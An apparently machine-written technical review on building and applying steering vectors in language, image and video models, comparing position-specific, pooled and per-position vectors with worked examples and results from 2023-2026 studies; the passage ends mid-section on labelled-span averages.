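# Position-specific and position-averaged steering vectors: control, naturalness and transfer

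## What a steering vector is and where position enters

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a neural network's internal activations while it runs, to change what it produces. The weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same. People have used steering vectors to make language models refuse more requests, flatter their users less or bring up weddings, and to turn a rolling ball around in a generated video. Researchers usually build the vector from differences between examples that show a concept and examples that do not, as *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes.

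Two methods from 2023 set the pattern for language models. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) introduced Activation Addition, and *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) followed a few months later. (Later work mostly cites the second paper as Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues, because the conference version uses the first author's other surname.) The two methods take activations from different places in a text and add the result in different places. Anyone who builds a steering vector has to choose where to do each, and these choices affect how strongly the vector acts, how natural the output remains, and whether the vector still works on inputs unlike the ones it came from.

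### Layers, positions and activations

A language model splits its input into a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each place in the sequence is called a position. At every position, the model computes a list of numbers called the activation. In GPT-2-XL, an older model that Turner and colleagues steered, this list has 1,600 numbers.

The model is a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the activations and adds it back to them, so every position has a running total that passes from layer to layer. Researchers call this total the residual stream, and both of the 2023 methods add their vectors to it. After the last layer, the model turns the total at the last position into probabilities for the next token. Below, h_s is the activation at position s in the chosen layer.

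Information moves between positions through attention, a part of each layer that lets one position draw on the activations of others. In these language models, a position can't draw on later ones, so position 3 can draw on positions 1 and 2 but not on position 4. Only the last token of a text can therefore hold information from all the others, and *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) gives this as its reason for taking activations there. A vector added at one position also affects later positions, because they draw on the altered activation.

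Image and video models of the same general design work on patches instead of words. The three video models in Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026), *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, compress a clip, cut it into small blocks of space and time, and arrange the blocks in a sequence. Each position corresponds to a fixed place in the picture and a fixed stretch of the clip, and attention runs both forwards and backwards across the whole clip. The models start from noise and denoise all positions together over many steps. By contrast, a language model adds a position with each token it writes, so a rule like "add the vector everywhere" covers positions that did not exist when generation began.

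### The difference in means and the additive update

Suppose the concept is approval and each activation has only two numbers. Here are invented activations for four three-token texts, two approving and two not.

| Text | h_1 | h_2 | h_3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| what lovely weather | (1, 0) | (3, 2) | (2, 4) |
| what splendid music | (1, 0) | (3, 0) | (4, 2) |
| what dreadful weather | (1, 0) | (−1, 2) | (0, 1) |
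| what awful music | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, −1) |

The h_1 column is constant because all four texts start with the same token, which has no earlier context. The h_3 column varies, even though "weather" and "music" each appear in one text that expresses approval and one that doesn't, because attention has carried some information from the adjective forward to the noun.

The difference in means at position s is the average of h_s over the texts with the concept, minus the average over the texts without it. At position 3 the approving texts average (3, 3) and the others average (0, 0), so the difference is (3, 3). At position 2 the averages are (3, 1) and (0, 1), so the difference is (3, 0). At position 1 the difference is (0, 0).

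To steer, the researcher replaces an activation with

h_s + αv

where v is the steering vector and α, the strength, sets how far to push. A negative α pushes away from the concept. Take a new text, "the long meeting", with activations (0, 1), (1, 1) and (−1, 2). Adding v = (3, 3) at position 3 with a strength of 2 turns (−1, 2) into (5, 8), and the remaining layers carry on from there. Those layers are not linear. A fixed vector can serve in many contexts, as *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) notes, but its effect on the output depends on the activation it joins and on what the rest of the network computes from the sum.

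The linear representation hypothesis is the standard explanation for why adding a fixed vector to a model's activations has a sensible effect. It holds that a model stores a concept as a direction in activation space. Turner and colleagues add that a direction, such as the one for love versus hate, stays roughly the same across a broad class of inputs. Gao and colleagues accept that concepts have directions but doubt that anyone can steer along one without disturbing others. A space of d dimensions has room for at most d mutually perpendicular directions, so if a model has more concepts than dimensions, some of their directions must overlap. Gao and colleagues attribute much of steering's unreliability from input to input to this overlap, not to badly estimated vectors.

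Position adds the assumption that the direction for approval is also the same at every position within an input. This may be false even if the direction is the same across inputs. In the invented example, (3, 0) and (3, 3) point in different directions.

### Reading a vector and adding it are separate decisions

Calling a steering vector "position-specific" may mean that it was extracted at one position, applied at one position, or both. The extraction position is where a researcher reads activations, and the application position is where they insert the vector. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) separate the two in their notation. A "readout policy" selects or averages positions in the source text, a construction rule turns the results into v, and αv then enters the model. They kept the last step fixed and found that varying the source text and the readout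 greatly changed steering success on all three models they tried.

Changing where a vector is built and where it is added at the same time can make a result hard to interpret. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) studies models that write multiple-choice questions, and steers 200 cases to move the correct answer from slot A to slot B. Steering at the second-to-last token of the question worked better, and more consistently across layers, than steering at the last token. The paper suggests this is because the last token is usually a question mark, whose activations vary little in meaning, so a vector built there carries less information. That may well be right, but the comparison changed both where the vector was built and where it was added, so the result is equally consistent with a question mark being a poor place to add a vector.

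The table below shows the main combinations. Its middle columns continue the invented example, with a strength of 2 and "the long meeting" as the text to steer.

| Combination | Vector | Activations after steering | A method of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-position vector, added at one position | (3, 3), from position 3 | (0, 1), (1, 1), (5, 8) | *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* |
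| Single-position vector, added everywhere | (3, 3), from position 3 | (6, 7), (7, 7), (5, 8) | Contrastive Activation Addition |
| Pooled vector, added everywhere | (2, 1), the average over positions 1 to 3 | (4, 3), (5, 3), (3, 4) | The mean-over-tokens condition in Ye and colleagues |
| Per-position field | (0, 0), (3, 0) and (3, 3), each at its own position | (0, 1), (7, 1), (5, 8) | Activation Addition |

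A shared vector is one that is added unchanged at many positions, whether it came from one position or from an average over many. In the example, the pooled vector is the shorter of the two shared vectors, partly because position 1 adds nothing to the sum but still counts in the number of positions it is divided by.

Papers differ in what they mean by adding a vector "everywhere". Panickssery and colleagues add it at every position after the user's prompt. Ye and colleagues also add it only while the model is generating. *Scaling laws for activation steering* adds it at every token position. Some version of steering everywhere is the default for language models. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) describes a fixed intervention at every generation step as the general practice, and presents its own method, which skips tokens, as a departure.

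A shared vector, unlike a field, fits an input of any size. The image and video vectors in *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), for instance, carry over unchanged from one resolution to another. A field of three vectors has no vector for a fourth token, and someone has to decide how to align the field with a new text.

### Activation Addition

Activation Addition needs only two prompts. For the pair "Love" and "Hate", Turner and colleagues run the model on each, padding the shorter prompt with spaces if the token counts differ. They record the activations entering one layer and subtract those for "Hate" from those for "Love" at each position. They then multiply the differences by a strength and add them to the activations of the user's prompt at the same layer, starting at the first token. Given "I hate you because", the unsteered model wrote "you are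 the most disgusting thing I have ever seen", while the model with the love vector wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

This recipe doesn't average over positions, so it produces a per-position field, though usually a very short one. GPT-2's tokenizer puts the same marker in front of every text, and the difference at that marker is always zero, for the same reason that the h_1 column above is constant. A contrast one token long therefore leaves a single non-zero vector, and in that case the method belongs in the first row of the table. Panickssery and colleagues summarise Activation Addition as one vector added at the first token position. The published algorithm is more general, since a contrast between two whole sentences yields a different vector at each of several positions.

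A field this short may change only the opening of the prompt, but attention carries the change to the rest of the text, and that can be enough to steer the output. With a wedding vector added at the best layer, more than 90% of completions contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without steering. The additions could be very large, however. For "Anger" minus "Calm" at a strength of 10, Turner and colleagues calculate that the addition was nearly ten times the size of the activation it was added to, so roughly 90% of what the next layers received came from the vector rather than the prompt.

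They aligned the steering vector with the first token throughout their main experiments. When they tried other alignments, later positions gave stronger steering, but changing the very last position reliably broke the syntax. They guess that attention has no chance to incorporate a change made at the end of the prompt.

The method can be sensitive to the choice of prompts. "Love" minus "Hate" made the continuation of "I hate you because" friendly, but "Love" minus a blank did not. With only one pair, the vector includes any other differences between the two prompts along with the concept.

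### Contrastive Activation Addition

Panickssery and colleagues answered that problem with data. They replaced the single pair with hundreds, each built from one multiple-choice question. One copy of the question ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour, such as agreeing with whatever the user believes; the other copy ends with the letter of the opposite answer. The two texts differ in a single token. The researchers read the activation at that letter in both, subtract, and average over all N pairs:

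v = (1/N) Σ_i (h⁺_i − h⁻_i)

Here h⁺_i and h⁻_i are the activations at the answer letter in the two copies of question i. Because the examples come in pairs, this average of differences equals the difference in means.

The vector is extracted at a lone "A" or "B" but applied in ordinary sentences, so the two kinds of position have little in common. It still works, though unevenly. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat model, steering at a strength of 1 raised the average score for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction or modification by people) from 2.82 to 4.70. The refusal score stayed at 4.62. GPT-4 graded the free-form answers on a ten-point scale.

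Activation Addition had added its vector at only a few positions. The first author's reason for adding the vector everywhere was that a vector from a large set of contrasting examples carries less noise and encodes the intended variable more closely. There is then less reason to expect it to work especially well at one particular position, and it makes more sense to think of it as tilting the model's output in general towards one class of responses. The claim about noise and encoding is sound, but the conclusion about position doesn't quite follow from it. Every pair supplies its activations from an answer letter, so averaging over more pairs doesn't remove anything peculiar to answer letters in that contrast. The corrigibility result is better evidence than the low noise that the direction carries over to other positions, and the refusal result shows that a direction can fail to carry over.

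Panickssery and colleagues report that adding the vector at every position after the prompt limits how strongly they can steer before the text deteriorates. They suggest that a smaller, better-chosen set of positions might give a better balance between steering strength and text quality.

This method averages over questions, with the position fixed at the answer letter, so its vector is not pooled. A pooled vector also averages over the positions within each text. Averaging over questions cancels what changes from one question to the next, including the topic. It also cancels the answer letter, provided that the matching answer is sometimes A and sometimes B. This matters because Panickssery and colleagues found that activations always separate by letter. Averaging over positions cancels what changes along the text. In the invented example, averaging the two pairs at position 3 gave (3, 3),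 without using positions 1 and 2. Averaging over all three positions as well gave (2, 1).

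## What averaging over positions keeps and what it loses

In the invented example, the differences at the three positions were (0, 0), (3, 0) and (3, 3). The pooled vector, (2, 1), matches none of them. Whether this matters depends on how the model spreads a concept over positions, and anyone who builds a steering vector has to assume something about that.

### Three assumptions

Averaging over positions makes sense if a concept shifts activations at many positions in the same direction. The language of a text is a good candidate, because almost every word of a French text is recognisably French. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) found that language vectors averaged over all tokens worked better than those taken from the last token. The paper attributes this to information about language being spread through the whole sequence, while the last token may be only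 a punctuation mark.

A per-position field needs position s to play the same role in every input. Writing prompts to a template can ensure this. *SHIFT* (2026), a steering method for image models, uses pairs such as "an elephant" and "an elephant in cyberpunk style" and estimates a separate vector for each token of the prompt. In that example, "cyberpunk" comes fourth. In "a small red car in cyberpunk style" it comes sixth, so the vector estimated at "cyberpunk" would be applied to "car". Images have a similar problem because their layouts vary. The top left patch may show sky in one picture and a face in the next.

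A single-position vector depends on the chosen position encoding the concept. A language model's last token can draw on all the others, but it doesn't necessarily encode every concept. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) tested different tokens for 512 concepts and found that the choice could greatly change steering performance. For each layer, its method picks the token that attends most to the opening part of the prompt, on the assumption that this token is richest in features of the concept.

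### How much of the signal the mean keeps

Let d_s be the difference in means at position s, and let a be the average of d_s over all n positions. Each difference is then the average plus a remainder:

d_s = a + r_s

The vector a is the pooled vector. The remainders are deviations from an average, so they sum to zero, and for that reason the squared lengths separate too:

Σ_s ‖d_s‖² = n‖a‖² + Σ_s ‖r_s‖²

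The left side is the total signal over all positions. On the right, n‖a‖² is the part that survives when a replaces every d_s, and the rest is the squared error of that replacement. No other shared vector has a smaller error. This gives a natural measure of what pooling preserves:

share of signal kept = n‖a‖² / Σ_s ‖d_s‖²

The share is 1 if all the differences are identical and 0 if they average to zero. In the invented example, the squared lengths sum to 0 + 9 + 18 = 27 and n‖a‖² is 3 × 5 = 15, so the pooled vector keeps 15/27, or about 56%, of the signal.

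Now suppose the difference is u at k of the n positions and zero at the others. The average is (k/n)u. The numerator is then n × (k/n)² × ‖u‖² = (k²/n)‖u‖², the denominator is k‖u‖², and the share is k/n.

If 30 of an image's 1,000 patches show the object that the concept concerns, pooling keeps 3% of the signal, about what Kneifl and colleagues measured for a contrast in motion in a video model. The pooled vector is 0.03u, so restoring the full push u at those 30 patches means multiplying it by about 33, which also pushes each of the other 970 patches by u. The table below gives the squared error against the true field for u of length 1.

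| What the researcher adds | Error at the 30 patches | Error at the other 970 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| The pooled vector, everywhere | 28.2 | 0.9 | 29.1 |
| The pooled vector times 33, everywhere | 0 | 970 | 970 |
| The pooled vector times 33, at the 30 patches only | 0 | 0 | 0 |

By this measure, the pooled vector at its original length is barely better than no steering, and at full strength it is far worse. The last row shows that pooling has lost only the location, since the pooled vector still points exactly along u. Someone who can find the 30 patches by other means can recover what pooling lost.

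Every unwanted push counts equally toward the error, which is too strict for many purposes. A language model may still write good text after a push on tokens unrelated to the concept, and Contrastive Activation Addition depends on this. A small share is a sign that a shared vector can't reproduce the field, but the vector may still steer the model.

A large share doesn't prove success either. Suppose the 970 background patches also differ between the two sets of images, perhaps because one set is a little brighter, and this difference, w, is perpendicular to u and a tenth as long. The average is now 0.03u + 0.97w. The share rises from 3% to 26%, but the pooled vector points mostly towards brightness, because the weaker difference covers far more patches. Less than a tenth of the vector's squared length lies along the concept.

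*Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) warns of this kind of dilution when people read concepts from text, and compares averaging with using only the last token and with max pooling, which takes the largest value of each number in the activation across all tokens. The last token worked best for recognising environmental content, and max pooling for social and governance content. Max pooling preserves rare signals but is more sensitive to outliers. It is also a doubtful way to build a steering vector, because each number may come from a different token, so the result may not resemble the activation at any token.

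### When signs cancel

Differences with opposite signs cancel. If 500 patches carry u and 500 carry −u, the pooled vector is zero and has no effect at any strength. Partial cancellation is nearly as bad. If 20 of 1,000 patches carry u and 10 carry −u, the average is 0.01u and the share is a third of one percent. Multiplying the average by 100 restores full strength but pushes the 10 patches that carry −u in the wrong direction.

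In video, for example, one could subtract the final frames of clips in which a ball has rolled left from those of clips in which it has rolled right. The difference is "ball minus floor" at the right edge and "floor minus ball" at the left edge, and these cancel when averaged. But suppose the patches showing the ball also carry a component p when it moves right and −p when it moves left. With b for the difference between ball and floor, the right edge has b + p and the left edge has −(b − p) = −b + p, so their average is p. Averaging removes the ball's location and keeps its direction of motion, which is what someone might want from a vector meant for other scenes.

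Averaging over positions cancels whatever changes sign from place to place, which may be the concept itself or a nuisance. A concept's direction may also vary without changing sign. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, cite earlier findings that the direction learned for a visual concept can depend on where the concept appears in the image. If the direction changes gradually across the image, averaging keeps only what the local directions have in common.

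### Averaging also reduces noise

The differences d_s are estimated from a limited set of examples, so they contain sampling error, which the discussion above ignores. Wenkmann and Garreau studied how much a concept's direction varies with the random sample of comparison examples. They proved that its variance falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of comparison examples, for several ways of computing the direction, including the difference in means. They found the same in experiments on images, tables, text and mixed data. The proof keeps the examples of the concept itself fixed, so increasing N does not correct for a small or unrepresentative set of those.

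A field over n positions has n times as many numbers to estimate as a pooled vector, from the same examples. GPT-2-XL has 1,600 numbers per activation, so a field over 1,000 positions has 1.6 million numbers, while a pooled vector has 1,600. Each number in the pooled vector is an average over the 1,000 positions as well as over the examples. If the noise at different positions were independent, averaging over positions would cut the variance by a further factor of 1,000.

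The noise at different positions won't be independent, because positions in one text share a topic and attention mixes their contents. If the noise at any two positions has a correlation of 0.1, the variance of a vector pooled over a thousand positions is about a tenth of the variance at a single position, instead of the thousandth it would be with independent noise. Pooling still helps, but adding more positions soon makes little difference.

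In the 30-patch example, pooling loses signal but reduces noise. Each vector is built from N matched pairs of images, and the noise in a single pair's difference at any patch is assumed to have an average squared length of 1, the same as u. For simplicity, noise at different patches is also assumed to be independent. The field's expected total error is 1,000/N, since every patch contributes 1/N. The pooled vector's expected total error is 29.1 + 1/N.

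With 10 pairs, the field has an error of 100 and the pooled vector has an error of 29.2. The field is more than three times worse than adding nothing, mostly because it adds only noise to the 970 background patches. Its error falls below the pooled vector's at 35 pairs, or at 344 if the noise has ten times the squared length. Regional pooling has an error of 1/N with N pairs, which is lower than both at any N, but the researcher has to know which 30 patches to average and add the vector only there.

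Kneifl and colleagues faced this shortage of examples. In Wan 2.1, one of the video models they used, an 81-frame clip has a grid of 21 × 30 × 52 = 32,760 positions, and they had 200 clips for each type of scene. They report that probes with separate weights for every position fail with limited samples. For physical quantities other than rolling direction, only probes on averaged activations scored well. Fitting a probe is different from taking a difference in means, but it has the same difficulty when there are far more numbers to estimate than examples.

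*PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 ways of turning a passage's activations into one vector, on 17 concepts and three language models. The score was the probability that a probe ranks a passage with the concept above one without it. Scores for plain averaging varied by less than 0.009 between models, while scores for the last token varied by 0.026. This supports the noise argument only indirectly, because it measures variation between models rather than noise between samples. It does suggest that results from averaging are less likely than last-token results to be specific to one model.

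### How one vector acts differently at each position

A shared vector, which is the same at every position, can still have very different effects at different positions. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* uses this to explain how shared vectors recovered at least 90% of the gains from reward-based training in six image models. The paper derives a formula for the part of the effect that passes through attention.

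In attention, each position has a query, and every position it can attend to has a key and a value. The score of position j for a query q is q·k_j/√d, where k_j is the key at j and d, without a subscript, is the number of entries in a query. Softmax turns the scores into weights by exponentiating each score and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials. The output is the weighted average of the values.

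Suppose an image patch reads both text tokens and other image patches, as it does in the image model Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Let m be the total weight that it puts on text. Write S_text for the sum of exp(q·k_j/√d) over the text tokens and S_image for the same sum over the image patches. Then

m/(1−m) = S_text / S_image

Now shift every text key by the same vector δ and leave the query and the image keys alone. Each score for a text token rises by q·δ/√d, so each term in S_text grows by the factor exp(q·δ/√d), while S_image stays the same. With m' for the new share,

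m'/(1−m') = m/(1−m) · exp(q·δ/√d)

Queries vary between patches, but the shift δ is the same for all of them. For example, suppose two patches each put 20% of their attention on text, their queries have four dimensions (so √d = 2), and δ = (2, 0, 0, 0).

| Patch | Query | q·δ/√d | Factor | Share on text before | Share on text after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 2, 1) | 1 | 2.72 | 20% | 40% |
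| B | (−1, 1, 0, 2) | −1 | 0.37 | 20% | 8% |

The same shift doubles patch A's attention to the text and cuts patch B's by more than half. A patch whose query is perpendicular to δ would stay at 20%. The effect also depends on the starting share. A patch with patch A's query but 98% of its attention already on text would only move to 99%.

The values usually shift as well. If every text value moves by γ, the output of attention changes by

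(m' − m)(T − I) + m'γ

where T is the average value that the patch reads from the text and I is the average that it reads from the image. For patch A this is 0.20(T − I) + 0.40γ, and for patch B it is −0.12(T − I) + 0.08γ. T comes from the prompt. A vector built without any knowledge of the prompt can therefore make one part of an image follow it more closely and another part less.

The formula is exact only if every text key moves by the same δ. In a real model, a normalisation step rescales each activation before attention, so adding the same vector at every token generally shifts the keys somewhat differently. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* also gives an approximate version for unequal shifts, which holds only for small changes.

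### When the shift cancels

The derivation assumed that each image patch attends to both text and image patches, and that the image terms in the softmax sum stay fixed. Some models instead use cross-attention, in which image patches attend only to text. A shared shift in the text keys then multiplies every term in the sum by the same factor, which cancels in the softmax and leaves the attention weights unchanged. A shared shift of γ in the values still adds exactly γ to every patch, because the weights sum to one.

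*Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* (2023) proved the same thing for biases, the constants that a trained model adds to all its keys or values. A key bias has no effect, and a value bias adds a constant to the output. In the video model Wan 2.1, which uses cross-attention for its text, adding a constant only to the input of the keys recovered none of the gain from reward-based training.

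A language model steered at every position might seem to be in the same situation, since every key that a token can read has moved. But its query has moved as well. If the query shifts by ε and the keys by δ, the product for position j becomes

(q + ε)·(k_j + δ) = q·k_j + q·δ + ε·k_j + ε·δ

The terms q·δ and ε·δ are the same for every j and cancel. The term ε·k_j varies with j, so attention moves towards positions whose keys point along ε. (Many language models rotate their keys by an amount that depends on position, so q·δ does not cancel exactly.) Steering everywhere in a language model moves attention mainly because the queries have shifted, whereas steering at selected text tokens in an image model moves it because only some of the keys have.

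Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, isolated the effect of steering the queries by adding their vectors to the queries alone. In contexts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens normally received 80% of the attention. Steering often shifted attention from these tokens to less informative ones, more so at higher strengths. Removing the parts of the vector that moved attention most restored the model's performance on other tasks, but also eliminated most of the steering effect. Blocking only the movement from important tokens to unimportant ones kept over 95% of the steering effect and reduced the damage to other tasks by a factor of five to seven.

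That evidence comes from vectors designed to act through queries, and other vectors may hardly use attention. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) studied steering vectors that improve reasoning in language models. A vector inserted after attention worked as well as one inserted before it, so the paper concludes that the vector inserted before attention wasn't working through it.

Even then, the effect can vary by position because the other parts of each layer are not linear. For example, some units output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Adding 2 to the input of such a unit leaves the output at 0 if the input was −3, but raises the output from 1 to 3 if the input was 1.

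### Failures that have nothing to do with pooling

In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) give a good reason to be cautious about blaming averaging when a pooled vector fails to steer. They studied video encoders, which turn a clip into activations but don't generate video, and tried to change the direction in which a simulated ball appeared to be moving.

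They first trained a linear probe to read the direction from activations averaged over all patches. Then they removed the part of the activations that the probe used, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated this until the probes could no longer read the direction. About a third of the way through the network, they had to remove roughly 40 to 50 separate features to reach that point.

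They steered by changing the activations so that a chosen number of these probes would all output the target direction. They measured the result with a separate probe trained on other clips. Before steering, its output was on average 83 degrees from the target. The error stayed above 50 degrees with one to five steering probes and fell to 12 degrees with 20 probes. Each probe predicts a sine and a cosine, so 20 probes cover 40 dimensions.

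Averaging can't explain why a few probes failed, because the successful attempts used the same averaged activations. Averaging is easier to defend in these middle layers than elsewhere. In early layers, information about direction was tied to particular parts of the frame. From about a third of the way through the model, direction could be read from single patches, and a probe trained on one half of the frame began to work on the other. So the model had spread the concept over many positions, much as averaging assumes, but one steering direction still wasn't enough to control it.

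The result may not carry over to models that generate video. Joseph and colleagues measured success with a probe rather than by watching a ball change course, and they say that video generators may store motion differently. Kneifl and colleagues did reverse a rolling ball in generated clips with just one vector per position, but choosing between left and right is much coarser than setting an angle and may need fewer dimensions.

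In Agarwal's comparison on language models, concepts that probes could detect well were often hard to steer, whichever pooling rule was used. The differences in steering between pooling rules were small enough that random variation in the generated text could explain them. The benchmark therefore doesn't show which rule steers best, but it does make pooling an unlikely cause of the generally weak steering.

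Gao and colleagues find another cause in the individual input. Any estimated vector deviates a little from the ideal one for a given text, in a way that may favour the target concept or its competitors. They show that one can estimate the size of this deviation in advance, but not which of the two it will favour. One vector can therefore succeed on a text where another fails, even if both are at nearly the same angle to the ideal, and regardless of which positions they came from.

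## Choosing which tokens of a text to read the vector from

A text of 300 tokens has 300 activations at each layer, and a steering vector usually comes from one of them or from an average. The common single-token choices are the last token of the prompt, a marker in the chat template, and the answer to a question. Averages may cover a labelled passage, a whole text or the model's response. The choice can determine whether a concept seems steerable. In one experiment on fears of particular things, reading the vector one token earlier raised the success rate from 9% to 75%.

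### Tokens at the end of the prompt

The last token of a prompt is a natural choice because its activations can contain information from all the earlier tokens, and because the model computes the first token of its reply there. In a chat model, that token comes from a template that software wraps around each message. A Llama 3.1 prompt ends with four template tokens that introduce the model's turn: a header-opening marker, the word "assistant", a header-closing marker, and a line break. These tokens are the same in every prompt, so any difference in activations between prompts at these positions must come from the text before them.

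*Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* compares the four tokens on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Its 512 concepts fall into five classes: fears, places that someone loves, personas, fields of expertise and moods. For each concept, the researchers used 400 prompts asking for the model's thoughts on a general statement, such as "Truth is objective". Half of the prompts began with a prefix such as "Personify someone who is afraid of marriage." At each layer, they trained a predictor to tell the two halves apart and used the direction its predictions were most sensitive to as the vector. This method is called a recursive feature machine. They added the vectors at every position and in every layer except the first.

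They then asked each steered model five questions, and GPT-4o judged whether the answers expressed the concept. A question counted as a success if any of the strengths they tried produced a suitable answer. The rates in the table therefore assume the best strength for each question, and would likely be lower with a single strength fixed in advance.

| Vector read from | Fears | Places | Personas | Expertise | Moods | Average |
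|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | 74.5% | 76.7% | 46.4% | 36.3% | 72.5% | 61.3% |
| "assistant" | 9.3% | 6.7% | 24.7% | 13.5% | 78.8% | 26.6% |
| Closing marker | 10.3% | 20.0% | 62.5% | 54.7% | 99.0% | 49.3% |
| Line break | 12.1% | 23.3% | 33.4% | 33.9% | 96.9% | 39.9% |
| Token chosen by attention | 72.7% | 77.9% | 62.7% | 78.6% | 99.0% | 78.2% |

All four tokens can draw on the user's whole message, but their average success ranges from 26.6% to 61.3%. The opening marker works far better than the others for fears and places, but it is the worst of the four for moods, where the closing marker is almost perfect.

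The opening marker works as a source even though it has no meaning of its own, so a token's meaning is evidently a poor guide to how much the model stores there. This also casts doubt on the suggestion, in the study of multiple-choice questions, that a final question mark is a poor source because its meaning varies little.

In two published samples, the weaker vector conveyed the general type of character but not the particular one. Asked for the scariest thing in the world, a model steered towards a fear of bacteria with the closing marker's vector described "a never-ending nightmare". With the vector from tokens chosen by attention, it described tapeworms in contaminated water. A model steered towards a behavioural economist with the line break's vector called itself a cognitive psychologist. This might explain why moods are easy to steer from almost any token, since a mood doesn't need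 a particular object. But the researchers chose these samples to illustrate failures, so the samples can't show how common this kind of failure is.

The choice of token also matters for other ways of computing the vector, and the best token for one method may be a poor choice for another. With a plain difference in means, steering toward fears still succeeded 72.5% of the time when the vector was read from the opening marker, and less than 7% from any other token. But success for expertise at the opening marker fell to 9.2%, from 36.3% with the recursive feature machine. With linear regression, the closing marker overtook the opening marker on average, with 40.2% success against 34.2%.

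### Choosing a token by attention

A researcher could use a different token at each layer. With four tokens and 32 layers there are 4³² combinations, far too many to test, so the researchers needed a rule that didn't require steering. Theirs picks the token that attends most to the prefix, in four steps:

1. Run the model on the prompts with the prefix and record the attention weights at each layer.
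2. For each candidate token in each prompt, add up the attention it gives to all the tokens of the prefix.
3. For each candidate, keep the largest of these totals over all the prompts.
4. At each layer, read the vector from the candidate with the largest result.

In symbols, the token chosen at layer ℓ is

t_ℓ = argmax_t max_p Σ_j A_tj(p)

where A_tj(p) is the attention that candidate t gives to prefix token j at that layer in prompt p.

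Suppose the opening marker gives the prefix 30% of its attention in one prompt and 10% in another, while the closing marker gives it 22% and 24%. The rule picks the opening marker, because 30% is the largest single total. If step 3 used the average instead, it would pick the closing marker, which averages 23% compared with 20% for the opening marker.

The published rule, which takes a maximum, reached 78.2%, and the version with an average reached 73.1%. The maximum did better overall even though it depends on a single prompt out of 200, which might be expected to make it less reliable. With the average, places dropped from 77.9% to 52.7%, which accounted for most of the loss, but personas improved from 62.7% to 68.3%.

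Most of the improvement comes from matching the token to the type of concept rather than from changing tokens between layers. Taking the best fixed token for each class from the table gives an average of 73.5%, 12 points above the opening marker alone, and the rule adds another 5 points. For expertise, however, the rule reached 78.6%, while no fixed token did better than 54.7%. Someone with only a few concepts to steer could get much of the benefit by testing all four tokens.

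The researchers also tried choosing the token whose activations differed most in size between the two sets of prompts, but this worked less well. They suggest that a large difference can have causes unrelated to the concept, such as a change in position, because a prefix makes the prompt longer and the template tokens then come later in the sequence.

Even at a well-chosen token, the concept may be strong in one prompt and weak in another. A prefix about being afraid of snakes matters more for "What is your greatest fear?" than for a question about the colour of the sky. The researchers therefore labelled each prefixed prompt with its attention to the prefix instead of labelling them all as 1. Average success rose from 78.2% to 94.8%, and a wider range of strengths didn't account for the gain. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, however, the change lowered success from 83.0% to 72.5%,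 and the new labels did slightly better than the old ones only after the researchers tripled the number of prompts. A difference in means doesn't use graded labels, so it would need to be weighted to include them.

The attention rule is directly usable only when a prefix or some other known stretch of text introduces the concept, not when the contrast lies in the answer or runs through the whole text. The experiment also compared only single template tokens, so it doesn't show whether averaging over the prompt would have worked better.

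### The answer token

Contrastive Activation Addition reads its vector at the answer token, where the contrast is sharp but includes the difference between the answers themselves.

In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) compared this method with reading at the end of the prompt. They used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat model and 36 sets of questions, each about a different behaviour. Some of their seven prompt formats included the answer, and there they read the activation at the answer token. In the others, they read it at the last token of the prompt, just before the model would answer. Those formats had no answer to distinguish the two sides, so they needed an instruction or five worked examples that encouraged the behaviour on one side and discouraged it on the other. All test prompts had the same form.

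Every format shifted the model towards the desired answers on average, and none was clearly best. Steering was unreliable in all of them, shifting the model away from the desired answers on about a third of the test questions. Vectors built from the same questions in different formats often pointed in very different directions, with cosine similarities ranging from 0.07 to 0.86 (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones).

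Two almost perpendicular vectors can steer the same behaviour, possibly because each contains a small shared part, which does the steering, and a large remainder specific to its format. If the vectors have the same length and their remainders are unrelated, their cosine similarity is the shared part's fraction of the squared length. A similarity of 0.07 would then mean that 93% of each vector's squared length is specific to the format. Alternatively, the model may use several directions for one behaviour, as the video encoders of Joseph and colleagues did for a ball's direction of motion, and the vector from each format may capture a different one. Cosine similarity alone can't distinguish these explanations, but steering with the shared part and the remainders separately could test them.

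Sampling noise doesn't explain the disagreement. When Braun and colleagues drew repeated samples of 200 to 500 examples in one format, the resulting vectors were nearly the same, with similarities above 0.99. With only 5 to 30 examples, vectors from a single format varied too much to show the differences between formats. Adding examples therefore makes a vector more precise, but it remains just as specific to its format.

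The experiment shows that similar steering scores are no evidence that two positions hold the same direction. But the formats differ in both reading position and wording, so we can't tell from it how much of the disagreement comes from position.

### Averages over a labelled span

Some behaviours occur only at certain points in a long text. Reasoning models, for example, write out a chain of thought before answering and sometimes backtrack, abandoning one approach to try another. Averaging over the whole chain would dilute the signal from backtracking, and the last token may come hundreds of tokens after the backtracking has ended.

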